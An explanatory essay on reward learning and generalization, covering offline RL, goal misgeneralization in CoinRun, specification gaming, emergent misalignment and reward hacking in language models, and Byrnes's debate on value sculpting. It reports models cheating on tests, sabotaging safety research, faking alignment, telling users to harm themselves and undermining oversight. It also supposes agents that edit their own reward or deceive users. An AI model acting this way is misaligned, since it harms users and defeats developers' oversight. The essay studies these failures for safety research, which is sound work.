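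For small problems, theorists now know how much data is needed. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues were the first to work this out for lookup tables at every level of accuracy when the data covers only one good plan. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the question as settled for methods that use the data to build a model of the environment.

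Data that covers the best plan may not be enough when a program has to generalize. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, proved this for programs that start with a short list of possible value functions, one of which is correct. In their example, one of two opening moves leads to a place where the record shows the right final action, while the other leads to a place where the right final action is missing from the record. A program that knew all the right actions would do equally well in both places, so a program cannot tell from the correct values which place is safe.

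The safe opening move does have a slightly higher average reward. To detect a difference of Δ between the two moves' average rewards, the program needs a number of examples proportional to 1/Δ², unless the problem is small enough for it to trace where each move leads. Halving the difference therefore quadruples the data it needs. A program that could act would try both moves. Liu and colleagues write that an offline learner cannot use its own policy to help test which model of the world is right.

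### Which errors last

A learner that acts tends to correct values that are too high. If it values the Ethiopian restaurant at 10, it goes there, receives 3 and, with a learning rate of 0.5, lowers its estimate to 6.5. It then switches to the noodle bar, which it values at 8. Its estimate for the Ethiopian restaurant is still 3.5 too high, but the error no longer affects its decisions. Values that are too low, however, keep affecting its behavior through the hot stove effect.

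A learner trained only on a fixed dataset cannot test its value estimates for actions missing from the data, so both overestimates and underestimates go uncorrected. Because the learner takes the maximum over actions, the overestimates determine what it does and spread to its value estimates for earlier states.

| Learner | Unseen action valued too high | Unseen action valued too low |
|---|---|---|
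| Chooses its own actions | Tries it and lowers the value | Avoids it, so the error can last |
| Learns from a record | Keeps the error and acts on it | Keeps the error |
| Learns from a record, with pessimism | Lowers the value without a test | Lowers the value further |

Pessimism therefore replaces errors that lead to bad choices with errors that lead to missed opportunities. Suppose the Ethiopian restaurant would bring a reward of 3 in one town and 12 in another, but the diner's record is the same in both. The table shows the value of each program's plan from the bus stop.

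| Program | Restaurant's true reward is 3 | Restaurant's true reward is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning, with a guess of 10 | 2.7 | 10.8 |
| Pessimistic program | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Best possible plan | 7.5 | 10.8 |

The pessimistic program is safe in both towns, but it has not learned which town it is in. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that such a program avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high. This caution may be justified when the unseen action involves an untested dose of a drug, but it is harder to justify when the action involves an unfamiliar film.

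Designers can also make a program too pessimistic. *RankQ* (2026) points out that conservative Q-learning can lower an unseen action's value without limit, so long training can produce very large drops. The size of the drop depends on how long the program trained and how strong its penalty was, not on how bad the action is.

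## Why do trained AI systems pursue unintended goals in new situations?

Unlike programs that learn from a fixed record, most game-playing agents can test their guesses, because they choose their own actions and collect new rewards over millions of steps. Even so, an agent that has learned to earn almost every available reward can pursue the wrong goal when its surroundings change. The rewards it received were correct, but they were consistent with more than one goal, and it learned one that its designers did not intend.

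### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The character always started at the left, and the coin was always at the right end, beside a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the level.

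In these levels, an agent that heads for the coin and one that simply runs right get the same rewards. Those rewards could not show which goal was correct, just as dinners at the noodle bar could not show the diner's separate weights for spice and noodles. The researchers then put the coin in random places in new levels. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

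The agent still collected many coins by accident because they lay in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a repeat of the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small advantage may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible in their own version, and their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

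When Langosco and colleagues randomized the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin, and more randomization helped further. In those levels, running past the coin brought no reward, so the two goals no longer earned the same reward. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough to make their agent go for coins anywhere.

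Other tasks needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then placed the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner during training. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner.

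In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers later offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted. The training rewards did not favor color over shape.

### The value of the wall

The CoinRun agent had an "actor" that chose actions and a "critic" that learned to estimate value. To find out what these estimates depended on, Langosco and colleagues compared them across 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

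The actor had learned something different from the critic. When the researchers built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through, the critic gave the highest value to the position just before the wall. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped there, but this one ran through the wall and kept going right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Correcting an agent's value estimates may therefore not be enough to correct its behavior.

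An agent can also misjudge a means to a reward. In one game, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The update rule would therefore give keys a high value, because a reward usually followed collecting one. The test had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected every key before opening the last chest, even though the spare keys brought no reward and collecting them delayed the reward for that chest.

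### How this differs from specification gaming

Specification gaming results from a flaw in the reward function itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites a boat-racing game whose designers wanted fast laps but rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap.

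Scoring the unwanted behavior with the original reward function separates the two failures.

| | Boat race | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| What training rewarded | Hitting targets, although the designers wanted fast laps | Getting the coin, as the designers wanted |
| Unwanted behavior | Circling through the same targets | Running past the coin |
| Score under the training reward | High | Low |
| Likely remedy | A different reward function | More varied training levels |

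The boat's behavior satisfies the reward function but not the designer's intent, while the CoinRun agent's behavior satisfies neither. Researchers do not always distinguish goal misgeneralization from specification gaming. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization among several synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking, another name for specification gaming.

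Goal misgeneralization also differs from incompetence. Shah and colleagues apply the term only if the system could still achieve the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little retraining, but its behavior fits some other goal instead. They illustrate this with an agent that had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed each episode. The agent received a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner.

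The researchers then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent moved skilfully around the obstacles, but it followed the anti-expert and collected repeated penalties. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, where it achieved nothing useful but incurred much less penalty.

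The agent could also see its past rewards, because its designers included them in its observations. So it had evidence that following its partner was a mistake, but its training had never required it to use that evidence in this way.

Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test of whether behavior is aimed at a goal. The test compares how likely the behavior is for an agent pursuing some goal with how likely it is for a policy that pursues none. In a simple grid, a path to the goal's former location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. The probability was about 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so researchers still have to judge complex systems by inspection.

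It can be hard to judge whether a failure is goal misgeneralization, even in a well-documented system. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings, once gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that raters had seen few harmful questions, so the goal of giving informative answers fitted their ratings as well as the intended goal did. But the raters had been told to put helpfulness first. If they had rated similar answers highly, the model was doing what its training rewarded, and the case would not be goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues also caution that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so these examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

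### A reward that mistakes means for ends

In the game with keys and chests, the reward function was right, but the agent overvalued a means. Marklund and colleagues study the case in which the reward function itself treats a means as an end. They distinguish **terminal goals**, which a person wants for their own sake, from **instrumental goals**, which a person wants because of what they lead to. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, an assistant that learns only from her choice cannot tell whether she enjoys vegetables or dislikes them but wants to be healthy.

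Their formal example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

| State | Human's reward per step | Effect of "move" | Effect of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise no change | No change |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | No change |
| Terminal goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

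The person wants the highest average reward per step. Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. An agent that always moves spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 over those 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. The worst possible agent goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

The instrumental goal nevertheless has a high value, because a large reward comes next. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 16.8 and the terminal goal about 18.9. Now suppose the agent's reward function r̂ mixes the human's reward r with these values V:

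r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

Marklund and colleagues call β the degree of conflation. The table shows what happens to the example as β rises.

| β | Mixed reward per step for staying at the instrumental goal | Mixed reward per step for always moving | Human's reward per step from the better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.55 | 1.31 | −1 |

When β passes about 0.13, the best plan changes, and an agent that perfectly maximizes its reward produces the worst possible result for the person. If M is 1,000 and reaching the instrumental goal takes 1,000 steps on average, a β of 0.003 is enough. The paper proves that in this three-state example, any fixed degree of conflation, however small, leads to the worst result if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

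Conflation can arise from a common method of learning rewards from people. A person chooses between pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior, and the method finds the reward function that best explains her choices, assuming that she judges each clip by the total reward within it. But she may also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends, and prefer the clip in which the agent finishes closer to success.

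Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method then learns the person's values instead of her rewards if each comparison is between two single steps from the same state and the comparisons link all the states. The learned reward differs from V only by a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state example, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.08 when ε is 1/15.

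Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. They cite an earlier experiment in which an agent with a learned reward function, playing the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there. The ladder led toward a key the agent needed to complete the level. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. If it earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, and none after she is cured and leaves, it may never have her try to resist for longer.

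The theorems do not show how often this happens in practice. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for most real reward functions to meet. Their model also assumes that the person knows V exactly. Real people estimate what will follow, so an agent that learns from their choices may also learn their mistakes about outcomes they have never experienced.

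### What reward reaches in a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of mostly human writing, which is called pretraining. Its developers then adjust it further through fine-tuning. They may train it to imitate example answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a person or program scores them.

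Suppose a model samples four answers to a programming question, and two pass the tests. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.5. One common method makes the two answers above the average more likely and the other two less likely. Answers that the model did not sample get no score, and neither do answers to questions outside the training set.

A model uses the same weights for every answer, so training it on programming can change what it writes about medicine or politics. The reward does not measure those changes, which depend on how the model generalizes and on what it learned in pretraining.

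### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on programming answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call **emergent misalignment**. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity.

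Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, using about 6,000 questions in each. Training on wrong advice in any one area led the model to misbehave in others, whereas training on correct advice did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

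These models learned by imitating example answers, which might have carried hints of a bad character from the model that wrote them. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. A grader rewarded it for wrong answers about programming, health, law or car maintenance. The model received only a number for each answer it wrote, yet training in many of these areas again led to misconduct on unrelated questions. The misconduct spread further in a version of the model without safety training.

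The result shows that a reward confined to car maintenance can change what a model recommends to someone who needs money. It is not goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the researchers deliberately rewarded bad answers.

The size of the effect varies widely. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models on 168 questions outside their training areas, with eight answers to each. The misconduct rate was 26.8% after training on medical data, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports. But when *Activation Oracles* (2025) made half of the training data ordinary conversation, only one of its six models showed a significant effect, at 18% with a margin of 8 points. The other five showed almost none.

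Misconduct rates from different papers are hard to compare because they depend on the questions, the model that judges the answers, and the score that counts as misconduct. Domingues and colleagues therefore applied the same procedure to eight models and 13 training datasets, using 3,202 test questions. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and misconduct barely increased in these models. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in different ways.

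### Reward hacking that spread

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported that a more ordinary flaw in training could have similar results. They used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Jose and Stastny (2026) write in *Shallow Beliefs* that models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims.

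Specification gaming and generalization both contributed here. The reward function wrongly rewarded cheating on tests. The sabotage came from generalization, since the training tasks did not include sabotage and the reward function never scored it.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the main finding with Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights are public. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would often fail. A model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their misconduct in other settings rose as they learned to cheat, but it did not rise in models that never learned.

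The most informative comparison kept the rewards the same and changed only the instructions. In some runs, the prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this exercise. These models also learned to cheat, but afterward they behaved about as well in other situations as models that had never cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same result with this method, which is called **inoculation prompting**. Two models can therefore earn the same rewards for the same kind of cheating and still generalize differently. However, another replication, by Golechha and colleagues in 2026, found no measurable benefit from the method.

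Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model this understanding in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged, but these statements poorly predicted how learning to cheat would affect it. After it learned to cheat, its misconduct was worse than that of models trained without the documents. Average scores over ten measures of misconduct ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across the runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without them.

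In experiments with real coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking did not lead to broad misconduct, although the models did become more deceptive and more willing to undermine oversight.

### Why it spreads, and whether good conduct does too

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, and narrow training on bad answers makes it more likely to write as a bad character would. Wang and colleagues found patterns in GPT-4o's internal activity that grew stronger in the misaligned models, and called the most influential one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also traces the effect to representations of character that models have before fine-tuning.

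Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found more misconduct on questions that the original model represented as more similar to the training data. The correlation between distance from the training data and misconduct averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. This pattern resembles the generalization gradients of the people who avoided shapes similar to dangerous ones. Li and colleagues also found no general direction of misalignment that carried over from one model to another.

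Either way, the model's state before fine-tuning seems to matter. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal response to a question before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would answer afterward. Domingues and colleagues consider the explanation unsettled because the rival accounts rest on different models, data and training methods.

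Good training can also affect behavior outside its subject. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. After 200 harmless examples, the misconduct disappeared from their tests, and examples unrelated to ethics could work too. However, this restored conduct the model had shown before, which may be easier than teaching it to behave well in situations where it never has. Domingues and colleagues also cite work in which some remedies only hid the problem, so that models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their bad training.

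In another experiment, Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical positions. After the model learned to cheat, it took those positions. They conclude that such documents can create a new association much more reliably than they break an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. They also describe a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues in which the benefits of training on documents about good conduct often did not survive later training. Some evidence therefore suggests that good conduct can spread, but it is weaker than the evidence that bad conduct does.

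### How far the comparison with brains goes

In both brains and AI systems, the same rewards can fit several goals. The beekeepers who avoided every two-legged bee followed a rule that fitted what they had seen, and so did the agent that always ran right. But the beekeepers missed the contrary evidence because of their own choices, while the designers of CoinRun left it out of the training levels.

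Langosco and colleagues also compare training to evolution, and the goals that training produces to human drives. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many children as possible. When a person learns during her own life, however, the pleasure of food is part of the reward function, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well her learned values match her own rewards.

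Pretraining weakens the comparison with brains. Before it receives any reward, a language model has learned from descriptions of many situations, including how honest and dishonest people act in them. People also learn from what others say, but they feel hunger and pain long before they can read. A reward for cheating may affect a language model so broadly because the model, unlike a CoinRun agent, already associates cheating with other kinds of misconduct.

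Another difference is that developers often leave a language model's weights unchanged while people use it. If a user corrects a mistake, the model may do better for the rest of the conversation, but its weights stay the same. A person who receives the same correction can learn from it permanently.

Many language models also have no separate store of learned values. The method Jose and Stastny used compares sampled answers with one another and directly changes how likely each kind is. Researchers cannot look up the model's value for an outcome it has never reached, though they could with a table or the CoinRun critic. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes expects a future brain-like system to keep its beliefs and desires in separate learned structures. He notes that another researcher, John Wentworth, expects one structure to contain both. If Wentworth is right, correcting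 a system's desires without disturbing its knowledge could be much harder.

Finally, animals keep their reward functions throughout life. The salt-deprived rats had circuits that could respond to a predicted taste in a new bodily state. A typical reward function for a language model scores the answers the model produces during training. It is no longer running when the model later considers an action that was never scored in training, so it cannot evaluate that action.

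## Does continued learning remove the problem?

A language model with fixed weights cannot learn from what happens after training, but an agent that kept learning could. If it also kept its reward function, as animals do, each new thing it tried would bring a reward that adjusted its values. Many wrong values might then last only until the agent had acted on them once or twice.

Byrnes made this argument while criticizing a proposal by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, who expect future AI agents to learn mainly from their own experience. His main objection in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) was that such agents would engage in specification gaming. A reader replied that goal misgeneralization was more likely.

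Byrnes answered that misgeneralized values usually correct themselves. An agent that wrongly finds a plan attractive will carry it out, get less reward than it expected and lose interest in the plan.

Byrnes's main evidence is human history. People keep finding new things that strongly trigger their innate rewards, such as ice cream, video games and fentanyl, none of which existed a hundred thousand years ago. He argues that modern inventions should have little to do with those rewards if people's values mostly drifted away from them in new surroundings. He adds that a chess program may learn early on that losing its queen is bad and still discover later that sacrificing it can win the game.

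This evidence shows that people find many rewarding things, but not how many they miss. If everyone gave up a food after one bad batch, that food would not appear in the record. The self-correction also starts with the agent being attracted to something, so it does not help the diner, who values the curry house too low to visit it. Byrnes accepts that learning programs can get stuck this way, but he is writing about future programs that explore far more widely than today's. His argument therefore assumes that the agent overcomes the hot stove effect.

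### Irreversible actions and deliberate avoidance

Byrnes makes two exceptions. One is an action that the agent cannot undo. If the diner expects 10 points from the Ethiopian restaurant and gets 3, when the noodle bar would have given her 8, she loses 5 points. If she has already paid for a hundred dinners at the Ethiopian restaurant and cannot afford to eat elsewhere, she loses 500, even though she learns the truth on the first evening. Byrnes's own example is an agent that edits its reward function. Any later correction would come from the edited function, so it could not restore the old one.

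The other exception is when an agent deliberately avoids experiences that would change its desires, as Byrnes does by refusing ever to smoke. The diner might return to the curry house after reading a good review, but if Byrnes heard that cigarettes are more enjoyable than he thought, he would only have another reason to refuse them.

People sometimes go further and change the reward itself. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. In Byrnes's terms, the drinker is editing his reward function to agree with his learned values, whereas learning normally changes the values to agree with the reward function.

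People also protect their desires for the sake of a goal. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines a man in a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who is offered a meditation course that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. He refuses because being content would make him get less done. People do not always resist such changes, and they often welcome the ways their desires change with age and regard themselves as wiser. An AI system that understood itself well enough could also avoid experiences that would change its desires, which would preserve bad desires as well as good ones.

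### Conclusions that no reward contradicts

The reader objected that Byrnes was considering only slightly new cases. Suppose two people have had the same experiences, but one concludes that every mind capable of suffering matters, even if it runs on a computer, while the other concludes that only creatures of flesh and blood matter. Meals, injuries and friendships will affect both people's rewards as before, and the reader saw nothing in the human reward function that would correct either of them.

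Byrnes replied that human social rewards also respond to thoughts. If a person believes that a computer program is suffering, the belief itself could feel bad, and that feeling would be a real negative reward. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world. He argues that almost all reward functions in AI research are behaviorist, but that the ones behind human compassion are not.

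Byrnes illustrates the difference with an all-powerful being who offers him a button every day. On the first day, pressing it would put a speck of dust in the eye of a distant alien and prevent 100,000 people from contracting HIV. Byrnes would press it. By the tenth day, pressing it would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He would refuse, although nobody would find out and the aliens are too far away to affect him. An agent with a behaviorist reward function would get the benefit of each press and no penalty, so it would learn to keep pressing. Byrnes gets a penalty because the thought of the aliens' suffering hurts him.

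A reader of that essay doubted that everyone would refuse and guessed that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep pressing, and Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness to show that such a reward function is possible, without claiming that everybody has one.

A simpler example shows why brains might work this way. Innate circuits can detect a big spider in plain view, but they cannot directly detect one that is nearby and out of sight. Suppose a woman sees a spider and shuts her eyes. By generalization, "spider nearby, eyes shut" starts with a value of −8. If only the sight of a spider brings a negative reward, each moment with her eyes shut brings a reward of 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, and ignoring what happens next, the value rises to −4, then −2, then −1, so she learns that shutting her eyes solves the problem. But if the thought of the spider itself produces a reward of −8, the prediction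 error is −8 − (−8) = 0, and she stays wary.

Byrnes is right that the argument about unreached outcomes has a gap, because a learner rewarded for its thoughts can get a reward connected with an outcome it has never reached. But it is doubtful whether this reward can settle who is right about minds on computers. In Byrnes's account, the detector behind compassion updates only around other people, so its response to a suffering program would be generalized from encounters with human beings, and no later encounter with a program would correct it. If the detector responds in one of the two people and not in the other, each will get rewards consistent with the conclusion they already hold. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes later listed a wrong "moral circle" (the set of beings whose welfare an agent cares about) among the ways a machine with such drives could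 fail.

The objection that much of human morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning applies here too. The reader who raised it gave the example of utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Hardly anyone had utilitarian intuitions before the 18th century, but some people now feel them strongly. The reader suggested that these people first encountered utilitarianism as an idea, and that long exposure turned it into a learned value.

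Byrnes answered that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, especially from those they admire. Moral movements also appeal to innate motives such as compassion or indignation, which is why nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. This reply is reasonable, but the same motives can support very different conclusions, as the long acceptance of slavery shows. Byrnes concedes that innate drives may not fully determine the values people end up with.

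### Fear that confirms itself

Staying afraid of a hidden spider is useful if the spider is dangerous, but the same mechanism can keep someone afraid of a harmless spider, even if they meet one every day. In 2021, the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander called this problem a **trapped prior**. A prior is what someone expects before new evidence arrives, and it becomes trapped when it distorts the evidence that should correct it.

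Alexander's main example is a phobia of dogs. A patient sits in a room with a large dog that does nothing but wag its tail. She is terrified the whole time, so she remembers it as another horrible experience with a dog. Solomon's dogs kept jumping because they never stayed to find out that the shocks had stopped, but this patient stayed and still didn't learn that she was safe.

The update rule shows how strong the distortion has to be. Let V be the value she gives to meeting a dog and w the share of her reaction that comes from her own expectation. The dog supplies the rest, and a harmless dog contributes 0, so her reward is wV and her prediction error is wV − V. The table starts from V = −10 and uses a learning rate of 0.5.

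| Share from expectation (w) | Value after 1 harmless dog | Value after 10 harmless dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −0.01 |
| 0.9 | −9.5 | −6.0 |
| 1 | −10 | −10 |
| 1.1 | −10.5 | −16.3 |

Her fear slowly fades even when nine-tenths of it comes from her own expectation. Several readers raised this objection to Alexander, arguing that a calm dog should still be slightly less terrifying than she expected, so her belief should move in the right direction. The prior is trapped only if w is at least 1. A value above 1 would mean that panic makes the encounter even worse than she predicted. One reader suggested instead that people remember only a label, such as "dangerous", and forget that the dog seemed a little less dangerous than usual. Alexander acknowledges that he cannot say exactly why the brain would weigh evidence so badly.

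Byrnes offers a mechanism for the case where w is 1. Part of the brain learns to predict an innate reaction, such as a racing heart, and its prediction can also trigger that reaction. The heart then races as predicted, so there is no error to learn from. If just thinking of spiders triggers strong arousal, the brain has no independent signal that a garden spider doesn't warrant it. Byrnes thinks such a prediction may survive thousands of harmless encounters, though it won't always.

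More experience may not be enough on this account, because the kind of experience also matters. To treat a fear of dogs, therapists often start with pictures, then a caged puppy, and only later a large dog. Alexander draws on a theory that the brain gives less weight to its senses when an experience is unbearable. If so, a picture might keep w low enough for the patient to notice that nothing bad has happened. His claim that starting with a large dog tends to fail is less secure, and he presents the whole account as a hypothesis. Patients do recover from phobias, so the trap is not permanent in general.

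### When correction makes values worse

So far, correction has meant bringing a learned value closer to the reward function, which helps only if the reward function is right. Byrnes describes learning from reward as "sculpting" an agent's desires. Over-sculpting makes the desires fit the reward function so closely that they also fit its flaws, while under-sculpting fails to change desires that needed to change.

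Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent asked to improve someone's fitness could receive a reward based on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. Byrnes points out that the agent could raise the step count by strapping the person's tracker to a machine for shaking paint. Suppose the agent expects 10,000 steps from this plan and the tracker records 50,000. The prediction error is positive, so the agent raises its estimate of the plan's value. Continued learning has made that estimate a more accurate prediction of reward, but it has also strengthened the agent's preference for a plan that doesn't improve the person's fitness.

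Silver and Sutton propose letting users report how satisfied they are and using those reports to adjust the reward function. That function would not be fixed in the sense used here, but the rule that more reported satisfaction is better would be. An agent could raise reported satisfaction by pressuring or deceiving the user.

One possible fix is to stop updating the agent's desires once they look good, while its world model continues to learn. Programmers often stop training a model early because it tends to learn the broad pattern in its data before the random noise. Byrnes doubts that an agent would similarly learn good desires before bad ones. If a machine gets a negative reward when someone catches it misleading them, that experience fits both "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people." He expects the machine to learn the second rule first, because it is more directly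 connected to the other person's annoyance, so stopping early would preserve the wrong desire.

The result would also depend on which desires the agent happened to acquire before the updates stopped, which could vary with the order of its experiences or the random numbers used to set up its network. Byrnes regards this as a minor problem. He is more worried about **concept extrapolation**, which means extending a concept to cases unlike those in which the agent learned it. The podcast episode *18 - Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022) gives the example of a system that can recognize pictures of hot dogs and then sees a new combination of sausage and bread.

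Suppose a designer makes a machine want "human flourishing" and then freezes that desire. As the machine keeps learning about the world, its idea of flourishing changes. Eventually it considers a plan that fits some of the idea's associations and conflicts with others, such as talking an unhappy religious believer out of his faith. The frozen desire does not determine which associations should take priority. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects this kind of open-ended learning to create severe problems of its own.

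He thinks people underestimate the difficulty because they can consult their innate reactions when they judge whether some strange future would count as human flourishing. A machine without those reactions would have only the associations it had learned.

A reader objected that language models already reason sensibly about fairly unusual situations, using moral intuitions from human writing and later training. Byrnes accepted that the models of the time were basically fine and credited this mostly to their imitation of people. Human writing also includes a lot of science fiction, so a strange scenario may be less new to a language model than it seems. He expects future systems to rely less on imitation. This part of the disagreement is about machines that do not exist yet, and neither side has measurements to settle it.

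As another reader noted, an agent can have both over-sculpting and under-sculpting at once. It might exploit the step counter it uses every day and also have values that extend badly to situations it has never met. Finding the right amount of learning between the two may therefore not be enough. Byrnes proposes no general solution, but he thinks selective updating, as in his account of compassion, is more promising than stopping all updates.

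### An agent that questions its own reward

An agent might avoid some of these errors if it could tell when its values had become unreliable. Armstrong, the researcher in the podcast episode, built a small demonstration with a computer game. People flee across the screen from left to right, and the player must clear the obstacles in their way. Drilling removes an obstacle safely. The other command blows up the person in front, along with anyone nearby. The true reward is the number of people who escape, and a yellow bar at the top of the screen grows each time someone escapes.

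The agent had to estimate this reward from recordings of a human playing well, with labels marking each rescue. Its estimate was almost perfect on unseen recordings, but it had mostly learned to detect the growing yellow bar that always accompanied a rescue. The game also displayed a large yellow frowning face after each explosion, to show players that they had made a mistake. The face covered the bar in yellow, so the estimate scored it even higher than a rescue, and the agent learned to blow everyone up.

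Armstrong then had the agent compare the scenes that earned it the most estimated reward with the rewarded scenes in the original recordings. A program learned to tell the two groups apart almost immediately. It took longer to distinguish the first ten levels of the game from the next ten, so the difference was larger than the normal variation between levels. The agent could then show a person both sets of scenes and ask whether both deserved a high reward.

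The agent could also try to correct itself. In Armstrong's demonstration, it added the suspicious scenes to its data as examples of low reward and estimated the reward function again. The new estimate led it to drill constantly, which is close to the best strategy. The agent also saved almost everyone when it chose actions by the worse of its two estimates. But giving the original estimate twice the weight of the new one was disastrous.

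A reader who reran the experiment found that the agent's behavior had improved more than its understanding. The new estimate still responded to a growing bar without a rescue about as strongly as before (0.597 compared with 0.578), and it barely responded to a rescue when the bar did not move. The agent had never seen a rescue without the bar, so it could not learn from examples of what not to reward that the rescue was what mattered. The reader then added edited scenes in which someone escaped and the bar stayed still, and labeled them as rescues. With as few as 40 of these scenes, the estimate began responding to the rescue itself. A person had to supply this information because the agent could not have collected it by playing.

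To notice its error, the agent had to meet several requirements. It had to treat its reward function as an estimate of something else, since an agent that takes its reward as the definition of success has no reason to doubt a high score. It had to keep the original recordings and trust their labels. It also needed some idea of how much scenes normally vary, which it got from comparing levels. The agent discovered the error by blowing up simulated people in a game. Outside a game, it would have to make the same comparison on predicted scenes before acting, and those predictions would have to be accurate.

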